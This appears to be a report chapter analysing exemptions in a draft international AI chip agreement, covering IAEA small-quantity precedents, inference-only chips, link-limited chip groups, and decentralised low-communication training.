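Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for exempting small holders. Hospitals, factories and universities use small amounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA's inspectors would gain little by tracking every gram.

The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, which dates from 1974, exempts some material because of its use or type. For example, a country can ask the agency to exempt plutonium or enriched uranium used in gram quantities as a sensor in an instrument. A separate article exempts material because there is little of it. At a country's request, the agency must exempt material up to these totals for the whole country:

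- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and most depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium

Enriched uranium counts toward the one kilogram according to how useful it would be in a bomb. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so 5 kilograms at 20 per cent count as 1 kilogram. Below 20 per cent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. At 5 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, a country could have 80 kilograms exempted:

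80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1 kilogram

TPP does a similar job for chips by putting fast and slow ones on a common scale.

The limit applies to the country as a whole, so a hundred laboratories can't each have an exempt kilogram. A kilogram is also much less than a weapon needs. The IAEA's planning figures for one bomb are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the part of highly enriched uranium that matters for a weapon. The allowance for natural uranium is less strict, since 10 tonnes contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, but a government would have to enrich the uranium before using it in a bomb.

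Exempt material can also lose its status. If a country wants to process or store it with material under inspection, it must arrange for the exempt material to come back under inspection. Otherwise, a factory operator could mix the two and claim that any missing material was exempt. A chip agreement could similarly end a cluster's exemption as soon as its owner connected it to a monitored cluster.

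An older IAEA system, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), treated research more lightly without exempting it. Research facilities had to submit only accounting reports, at least once a year. The maximum number of routine inspections depended on the amount of material, measured in a weighted unit called the effective kilogram. A facility with up to one effective kilogram had no routine inspections, one with between one and five had at most one a year, and one with more than 60 had to admit inspectors at any time. The same scale applied to reactors, so a laboratory with a lot of material could not avoid inspections by being a research facility. A similar system would suit university clusters well, since a small cluster could file a yearly report and a national machine could have permanent monitoring.

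### The small quantities protocol

The IAEA also created an exemption for whole countries. Under a "small quantities protocol", the agency suspended most of its detailed inspection rules for a country that kept its nuclear material within the exempt totals and outside nuclear facilities such as reactors. The IAEA says it did this to reduce the burden on countries with little or no nuclear activity while keeping the system intact.

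The original text suspended too much. A country had to tell the agency before it exceeded the totals, and six months before it brought nuclear material into a facility. Until then it did not have to submit an initial report on its material, and the agency had no right to make its normal inspections. A government could therefore decide for itself whether it still qualified, and the agency could do little to check.

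In 2005 the agency's Board of Governors concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the system. At the time, 76 countries had one in force, according to the IAEA. The Board kept the exemption but made three changes, described in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006):

- A country could no longer have a protocol if it had a nuclear facility or had decided to build one.
- It had to give the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material, and design information as soon as it decided to build a facility.
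- The agency regained the right to inspect.

The reform was slow because the Board could not rewrite existing protocols without each country's agreement. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, reported that 26 of the 96 countries with active protocols still had the old text in April 2022. For 2024, the IAEA could not conclude whether nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 15 countries, all of which had the old text. The agency lacked the information to rule out cheating, which does not mean that any of these countries cheated.

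Saudi Arabia kept its old protocol while building its first research reactor. The IAEA reports that the protocol ended between July 2024 and June 2025, and that five other countries switched to the new text in the same period. The agency was still working to remove the weakness almost 20 years after the Board identified it.

The draft chip agreement has a similar weakness. Owners of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would not have to report them, so inspectors would often not know which sites to check. A one-page yearly declaration would be a small burden for a university and give inspectors a starting point. Negotiators should also agree from the start that changes to an exemption bind everyone already using it.

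### A limit for each buyer

The United States briefly adopted a much larger exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, its worldwide licensing rule of January 2025. A buyer outside the countries under American arms embargoes could receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million each year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 1,700 H100s

A White House fact sheet said that most chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, were below the exception's limit of 1,700 H100s a year. The exception would certainly have helped these institutions, since few universities buy that many. But the limit was more than a hundred times the threshold in the draft agreement, and 1,700 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a week.

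The exception also didn't limit the total for each country. The rule capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, but orders under the exception didn't count toward the cap. Thirty buyers that each used their full allowance could have brought 51,000 H100-equivalents into one country in a single year. A government or company that wanted more chips would have had a reason to set up more buyers.

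Two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the exception provides no evidence about how buyers would have behaved. The administration objected to the burden on companies and the effect on relations with other countries, not to this exception in particular.

### A national total for exempt clusters

The draft agreement also sets no national limit on small clusters, so a country could have any number of 16-chip clusters if their owners kept them separate. A limit could be modelled on the IAEA's rule, but the resulting figure would be only illustrative because it depends on which training run the parties most want to prevent.

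The IAEA's limit of one kilogram is 4 per cent of the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb, or 12.5 per cent of the plutonium. The table applies those shares to the number of H100s needed for two training runs, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation.

| Run to prevent | H100s needed | 4 to 12.5 per cent of that number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP in one year | 32 | 1 to 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 11,700 | 470 to 1,460 |

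The first total, four H100s, would be too small to help universities, since one academic researcher might use about that many. Even a modest university cluster has enough computing power to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so no national total could be both safe by the IAEA's standard and large enough to be useful to universities.

The second total is more practical. A country with an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exempt 62 clusters of the largest permitted size, and other universities would have to declare theirs. The IAEA gives every country the same total, which makes sense if the danger depends on the absolute amount. But an equal allowance for chips would leave American universities with far less per researcher than those in a small country, and large countries would probably demand more. Governments would also have to decide which universities to exempt. In the United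 States, the universities with the most research activity used about three-quarters of the computing time on national research systems from 2014 to 2023, so they might well take most of the allowance too.

A total of 1,000 would still leave a risk under the draft's stricter limit. Someone who could link all the exempt clusters and run them as efficiently as one machine would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The safe total therefore depends partly on how well distant clusters can train a model together.

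The total would also have to fall over time. If the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps dropping by a factor of three each year, an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to shrink to about 110 after two years to carry the same risk. The IAEA's agreement lets its Board raise the exempt quantities but not lower them. That made sense for plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little, but a chip agreement would have to allow reductions too.

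## Could inference chips and chips with slow connections be exempted?

An exemption for inference would let hospitals, banks and online services keep running existing AI models while an agreement restricted the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues want such uses to continue, but their draft does not exempt chips because they are used for inference. A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility even if it only answered customers' questions.

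An exemption could cover either chips built for inference that are bad at training, or ordinary AI chips whose connections to other chips are too slow for training. The second approach depends on training sending much more data between chips than inference does.

### Why training needs faster connections

Take a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 140 GB. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train it quickly, a developer usually gives a full copy to each of several groups of chips, which then repeat the same steps:

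1. Each group runs its own share of the text through its copy, which predicts every next token.
2. The group works backwards from the errors and calculates a correction for every parameter. The full set of corrections is the gradient. It has 70 billion numbers, so it also takes up 140 GB.
3. The groups send each other their gradients, average them and make the same change to every copy.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would cover about 2.4 trillion tokens. If the groups together process eight million tokens at a time, they have to exchange gradients about 300,000 times.

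Inference uses only the first step. The chips process a question, predict one token, add it to the text and predict the next. The parameters don't change, so separate copies of the model don't need to exchange data. Only the questions and answers have to be sent in and out, at about four bytes per token.

Suppose a 1 GB/s link connects two groups of 256 H100s. The table uses the draft agreement's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed.

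| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What each group sends | Gradients | Answers |
| Amount | 140 GB per exchange | 4 bytes per token |
| How often | After every 6.6 seconds of computing | Up to 1.8 million tokens a second |
| Rate needed to keep up | 21 GB/s | 0.007 GB/s |

Training needs about 3,000 times the data rate. Over the 1 GB/s link, each exchange would take 140 seconds, so the chips would be idle about 95 per cent of the time. The two groups would need about 505 days to finish the run together, while one group alone would need only 46, so a developer would gain nothing by linking the groups.

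By the same figures, however, a single group of 256 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under seven weeks without any outside connection. A limit on links therefore works only alongside a limit on the size of each group.

Inference also needs fast links between the chips within a group. A 140 GB model doesn't fit on one H100, so engineers split each layer of the model across several chips, which have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer. For a model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next, the chips exchange about 2.6 MB per token. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would have to move 26 GB/s between its chips. A rule that slowed every connection would therefore severely slow inference on large models as well as training.

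Training also takes more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the gradient and running averages alongside the model. Training this model that way needs 1,120 GB, which takes at least 14 H100s, compared with two for inference.

### Chips built for inference

Chipmakers already sell processors for inference, but the label covers very different designs.

| Product | Design | Could it train a model? |
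|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into the circuits | No, apart from small add-on parameters |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | 230 MB of very fast memory on the chip, no external memory | Impractical for large models |
| Amazon Inferentia2 | Same type of processor core as Amazon's Trainium training chip, with slower links | Probably, with suitable software |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Promoted for "the age of inference"; links up to 9,216 chips | Yes, and Google offers it for training |

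The HC1 is the easiest to exempt. Its maker, the start-up Taalas, fixes a model's parameters in the chip during manufacture, so nobody can use it to train a different model. The owner can load a small set of extra parameters to adjust the model's behaviour, but cannot change the original ones. However, the chip becomes obsolete when customers want a better model.

Groq's chip is harder to classify. Each chip has so little memory that running the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 600 of them, and holding everything needed for training would take nearly 4,900. The cost makes training unattractive, but still possible. A government that already owned thousands of these chips might accept the cost, and a later version with more memory would be less limited.

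Amazon's Inferentia2 and Google's Ironwood should not qualify. Inferentia2 does the same arithmetic as a training chip, and Ironwood is a powerful training chip that Google promotes for inference. An exemption for chips "designed for inference" would have the same weakness as one for cards marketed to gamers, because the maker could decide what to call the product. A better definition would require that the chip be unable to change the parameters of the model it runs.

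*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the technologies that need an early start because they would take years to develop. The later draft by Scher and colleagues could hinder that development, because its Article VIII restricts research on the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips", and a good inference chip is more efficient almost by definition. The technical body would have to permit this work explicitly.

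### Ordinary chips in closed groups

The US government considered an exemption based on the connections between chips when it tightened its export rules in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips. Chips with such a restriction could then leave the controlled categories. The Bureau's example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely among themselves, but whose communication with the outside was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in tamper-proof hardware.

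The research organisation RAND took up the question in a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They called this kind of group a "fixed set". O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the conditions it would have to meet:

- The maker assembles the chips into a group and authorises each one to connect at high speed only to the others in it.
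- The connection to anything outside the group is too slow for large-scale training.
- The chips test themselves for changes, such as altered control software or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

These conditions cause a practical problem because chips in large clusters fail fairly often. If no new chips can join the group, it shrinks with every failure. Allowing replacements would require somebody to authorise them without making it possible to add extra chips.

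O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks how many others it may communicate with. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved project and lower it afterwards. An adjustable cap is more flexible than a fixed set, but an attacker who could forge the regulator's instructions could also raise it.

Neither design has settled numbers. O'Gara and colleagues list group size and bandwidth as open questions, and the right values depend heavily on what an agreement is meant to prevent. The table shows how long one closed group of H100s would take to reach three limits, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

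| Chips in the group | 10^23 FLOP (draft's limit for further training of old models) | 10^24 FLOP (draft's main limit) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 128 | 9 days | 91 days | 25 years |
| 256 | 5 days | 46 days | 12.5 years |

The 128-chip group is an example from Scher and Thiergart, who consider limits on links one of the more promising ways to rule out large training runs. The limits would leave enough outside bandwidth for text but not for gradients. The Bureau was worried about very large models and willing to allow training at "a small or medium scale", so groups of 128 or 256 chips made sense for its purpose. Groups of that size would be much too big under the draft agreement. Newer chips would shorten all these times, so a limit should apply to a group's total computing speed instead of its number of chips.

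The draft agreement uses link limits differently. Its Article VII lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips, or between the chips and the rest of the data centre, to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. It also allows limits on operation rates and memory bandwidth. But these restrictions apply to clusters that owners have already declared, which remain under inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that with 2025 algorithms, low-bandwidth cables effectively limit chips to inference. They treat this as a way to make monitoring easier, and would have the owner switch the chips off if monitoring could not give enough assurance.

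That is a more cautious use of the same idea, because an inspector has some chance of noticing if somebody in a declared building replaces a slow cable with a fast one. Nobody would be checking an exempt building, so the restriction would have to hold for years against an owner who might want to remove it.

### The H20 as a test case

Chipmakers can design around a rule that limits the wrong feature. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, which limited operation rates but not memory bandwidth or the links between chips.

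| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Fastest single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, on two chips | 57 tokens a second | 48 tokens a second |
| Time for 1,000 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP | 78 days | 12 days |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's operation rate but can write a single answer about 19 per cent faster. Memory bandwidth limits the speed, because the chips have to read all 140 GB of parameters from memory to produce each token, and that takes longer than the arithmetic.

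This advantage holds only for some inference. When a server answers many people at once, it reads the parameters once and uses them for everybody, so arithmetic speed matters more. It also matters more for long questions, because the chips can process all the words together. At half their peak 16-bit speed, two H20s would take about 9.5 seconds to read a 10,000-token document, and two H100s would take about 1.4 seconds.

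The October 2023 rule partly worked as an exemption for inference. The H20 was slow at training models, but no rule limited how many a customer could join together over its fast links. It takes roughly 6.7 H20s to match one H100, so a company with 100,000 H20s could train about as fast as one with 15,000 H100s, though it would pay more for buildings and electricity.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the A800 and H800, Nvidia's earlier chips for China, as basically identical to the unrestricted versions apart from slower data connections and, for the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. The H800's connections still ran at 400 GB/s, 400 times the outside limit in the Bureau's example. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, a model about three times over the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Halving connection speed makes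 training less convenient, but a useful restriction would have to be hundreds of times stricter.

The government repeatedly changed its treatment of the H20, although the chip stayed the same. When it began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This closed the gap in the earlier rule, at least on paper.

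Three months later the government reversed course after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the United States had also used permission to sell the H20 as leverage in talks on tariffs and rare earths. The agreement to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue followed in August 2025.

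The H20 then lost much of its importance. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance, according to Tom's Hardware. But China restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China. The H20 and H200 are both Hopper chips. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

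This history suggests that no single party to a treaty should control an exemption. One government could grant, withdraw and sell permission for the H20 as its trade policy changed. The parties to a treaty would have little reason to invest in special inference chips if one of them could do the same with a treaty exemption.

### Training over slow links

The gap between the connection speeds needed for training and inference is shrinking. In low-communication training, groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Suppose the two groups of 256 H100s exchanged data after every 500 rounds of computing instead of after each one. They would compute for about 55 minutes and then exchange data over the 1 GB/s link for 140 seconds, so the exchange would take up only 4 per cent of their time.

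O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods of this kind to weaken both fixed sets and adjustable caps. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), fixed sets may offer modest near-term benefits but may quickly become less effective.

Drafters could set a much tighter limit, since inference needs little bandwidth. At 10 MB/s, a hundredth of the Bureau's figure, the link could still carry all the text that 256 H100s could produce. An exchange of 140 GB would take almost four hours, and the chips would be idle for 81 per cent of the time even with only one exchange every 500 rounds. If the developer compressed the updates to a quarter of their size, the idle time would fall to about half. A tighter limit helps, but each improvement in training methods makes it less effective, so an exemption of this kind should expire after a few years unless the parties renew it.

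The draft agreement also restricts research on distributed training methods that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. The restriction could slow further progress, but it can't remove methods that researchers have already published.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Producing the attempts is inference, so exempt chips could do much of the work.

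The share depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer learns from every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer generates eight attempts and learns from one, the share is:

(8 × 2) ÷ (8 × 2 + 6) = 73 per cent

Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than learning does, so its share of the chips' time can be higher still.

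A slow connection does little to prevent this, because the exempt chips send back text, which is small, and need a new copy of the parameters only occasionally. At 1 GB/s, receiving a 140 GB copy takes 140 seconds, which is less than 4 per cent of the time if it happens once an hour. Even at 10 MB/s, the developer could send a new copy several times a day.

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could spend 10^23 FLOP in 73 days on improving an old model. If exempt inference chips did 73 per cent of the work, the same 16 chips could support a run nearly four times as large in the same period, so the exemption would effectively raise the limit.

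The learning still has to happen somewhere, which is some reassurance. If it happens at a declared site, inspectors can ask where the training text came from, and the draft already requires developers to show them all the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The draft's definition of a training run covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. That seems broad enough to include generating the attempts, but the definition doesn't address cases where another company generates them on exempt chips. The agreement should state that generating attempts counts toward the run wherever it takes place. Even then, the rule would be hard to enforce against somebody who did the learning on undeclared chips, because the exempt cluster would look like any busy chatbot service.

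### AI systems that work on AI

The most serious objection is that inference can advance AI even if nobody trains anything on the exempt chips. AI models can write training code, design experiments and analyse the results. An exemption for inference would let a company run thousands of copies of such a model without telling anyone.

Scher and colleagues thought this risk was limited as of August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to contribute substantially to superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring would become harder if AI kept improving before an agreement took effect.

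That judgment applied to the models of August 2025, so negotiators would have to make it again for newer ones. Scher and colleagues noted that some major technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI would automate AI research and development ranged from 2028 to 2033. If those forecasts are roughly right, an exemption for inference could become dangerous within a few years, even if the exempt chips stayed the same.

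By a rough calculation, 256 H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model at 10 per cent of their 8-bit speed could produce about 360,000 tokens a second, enough for some 7,200 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The most capable models are probably much larger, so the same chips would run fewer copies of them, but those copies could still amount to a large research staff.

One reply is that AI researchers, human or not, need training runs to test their ideas, and the agreement would restrict those runs. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the draft allows runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, and a developer can learn a lot from many small experiments. Some useful work, such as improving the software that runs models, needs no training at all.

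Another reply is that the draft bans the dangerous research itself, whoever does it, but that ban works only if someone can see what the models are doing. From outside, a cluster that helps people with their homework and one that designs training algorithms both take in and send out text, so a restriction on links would treat both the same way.

### Which uses an exemption could cover

An exemption could safely cover chips with a modest, existing model permanently built in, such as a model that translates speech or recognises objects in photographs. The owner can't retrain the model, and connecting a thousand of the chips doesn't produce a better one. Each built-in model would need approval under the agreement, because a chip with a strong research model built in would be as useful for developing AI as ordinary hardware running the same model. The agreement could list approved models by name,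 as START I did with missile types. Such a list would be practical because each new model requires a new version of the chip.

Ordinary chips in small closed groups could have a more limited exemption. A hospital that uses an old model to summarise patient records, or a shop that uses one to answer customers, could keep its chips on site instead of moving them to a monitored data centre. The owner should still declare the group of chips and the model it runs. A group small enough to take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP has no more computing power than the draft already leaves unmonitored. The exemption would also need a national cap on such groups, because low-communication training might let them work together.

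The main rules should still cover three kinds of inference, even on chips that never train a model: generating attempts for reinforcement learning, producing training text for new models, and running AI systems that do AI research. An unconditional exemption for "inference" would release all three. An exemption based only on a low operation rate would too, as the H20 shows, because a buyer could make up for slow chips by buying more.

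Large public chatbot services are the hardest case. Most of their use is harmless, but they run the most capable models, and a few customers could use them for AI research. The draft would let their operators keep running them in declared facilities. The United States has begun to restrict this kind of access based on who the customer is. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. A chip agreement could similarly require large services to know which customers use the most computing and what they use it for. An exemption would make it impossible to check whether services met that requirement.

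## Could many exempt devices together train a frontier model?

The fastest gaming card would need about 151 years to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years. But an agreement might exempt millions of such devices, and their owners could link them over the internet. Nuclear treaties had no equivalent problem, because ten short-range missiles can't reach any farther than one. Linked chips can pool their computing power, and how well they do so depends largely on how much data they have to exchange.

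### What the devices add up to

The size of a pooled training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = devices × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Slow connections reduce what the run achieves, because training methods that exchange data less often usually learn less from the same number of operations. Dividing by a loss factor gives the size of an ordinary run, in one data centre, that would produce an equally good model:

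effective FLOP = total FLOP ÷ loss factor

Suppose 10,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards ran at half their rated 210 trillion operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 210 trillion × 0.5 × 8.64 million = 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a rough loss factor of 6 for 10,000 participants. At that loss, the model would be about as good as one trained in an ordinary run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table applies the same method to other numbers of cards.

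| RTX 5090s | Total FLOP in 100 days | Loss factor | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 3.8 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 6.0 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 9.4 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 15 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A million of the best gaming cards could perform more operations than that in 100 days, but the resulting model would only match one from an ordinary training run that used about an eighth as many operations as the cards performed.

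These figures are upper bounds because they assume that every card runs day and night and that nobody drops out. They also leave out memory limits. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32 GB card has room to train a model of only about two billion parameters. Participants would have to split a larger model among many cards, which adds a lot of communication.

The loss factor also protects an agreement less than it seems to, because a limit in FLOP counts every operation the chips perform, however little it achieves. In the example, 10,000 cards would exceed the draft's limit ninefold, although the model would be only slightly better than one trained at the limit.

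Old hardware doesn't rule out a large run either. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) calculated that, with an unlimited supply of the GTX 580, a 2012 gaming card, 16 million of them could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three months under ideal conditions. The cards would have cost about $5 billion. But the simulation assumed links of 1 GB/s between machines, more than 100 times as fast as a typical home upload connection.

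### Training with little communication

Ordinary training is far too slow for a large model over home connections. Assuming a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if participants exchanged full corrections after every step.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which built on earlier work on infrequent exchange. It works as follows:

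1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own share of the text.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
4. The groups average these changes and use the average to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones, which helps training.
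5. Every group receives the new model and starts again.

The DiLoCo paper found that groups of chips could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the data they exchanged by a factor of 500.

Compression reduces it further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a training run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, including 12 to record its position, while an uncompressed one would have taken 32:

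(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146

The participants kept a record of what they had left out and added it to later updates, so most of the information arrived eventually. They also exchanged data only once every 30 steps. Together, the omissions and the less frequent exchanges reduced the data sent by a factor of about 4,400.

When copies exchange updates only rarely, they drift apart in between, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by training models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight copies. Epoch AI calculates from the results that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5. The loss factors in the table above are based on the assumption that each further eightfold increase in copies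 reduces effective computing power by another factor of 1.5.

That assumption may be too pessimistic for large models. With eight copies, prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training. However, going from eight copies to 10,000 is a very long extrapolation, and new problems could appear.

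### What pooled runs have achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, and decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute chips. The technical methods overlap, but an agreement would have to deal with one owner in the first case and possibly thousands in the second.

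The table lists the main runs. Where the developers did not publish a total, the FLOP figure comes from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Size of run | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved groups of eight H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Further training of an existing model | More than 800 contributed machines |
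| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | At least 70 over the run, up to 20 at a time, each expected to have eight or more B200s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Not published | Google data centres in four US regions |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and the operator's own |

INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, showed that chips on different continents could train a model of moderate size. Each group of chips worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data, so the chips were computing 82 per cent of the time. For Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, the exchange took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

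Covenant-72B was also much better than INTELLECT-1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 32.7 per cent for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so Covenant-72B roughly matched a good open model from three years earlier. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training text make the comparison inexact.

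Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 differently, taking an existing model and training it further with reinforcement learning. Most of the contributed machines only generated attempts at problems, and this inference took about four times as much computing as the learning. Prime Intellect managed to coordinate the run, but Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They note that the fault may lie with reinforcement learning methods in general.

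Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on gaming cards. The start-up Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages, so each participant had to hold only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. Training reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Volunteers supplied only part of the hardware, because Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and kept four machines in each of the others.

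The total was still small. Under the assumptions behind Scher and colleagues' threshold, 16 H100s could have done the same number of operations in about 23 days. Hundreds of volunteers therefore achieved less than a single cluster of the largest size the draft would exempt could have. They did train faster than earlier volunteers. In a 2021 experiment described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), volunteers with consumer hardware spent 22 days on a run that would have taken eight V100s more than three months.

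Large companies have faster connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. In this version of the method, a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a broken or slow group of chips doesn't hold up the rest. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained in the two ways scored 64.1 and 64.4 per cent on standard tests.

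*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also tested chips of different generations together and added spare chips partway through a run. Increasing the number of groups of chips from four to 16 for part of the run cut the training time by 38 per cent without harming the model. Both results suggest that an owner of exempt chips could combine old and new ones as they became available. But the researchers tested model quality with at most 16 groups, all under Google's control.

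### How far pooled training is from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computing used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around mid-2031.

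Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last that long, because somebody would have to supply the chips. It used two existing networks to estimate how many chips a decentralised project might attract.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. This overstates how well the network could train a model, because protein simulations split easily into separate jobs that need little communication. However, gaming cards have since improved, and the same number of RTX 5090s would be about 24 times as fast, although few volunteers own the top card.

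Bitcoin's rewards have led people to build a network whose machines and buildings Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. That much money would pay for an AI data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the comparison is only about money. An AI network would have to offer its participants a similar reward, and it is unclear who would pay for it.

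From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large but were unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The runs published since then support its caution. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that compute, and Pluralis-8B used even less. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a larger one could already be under way.

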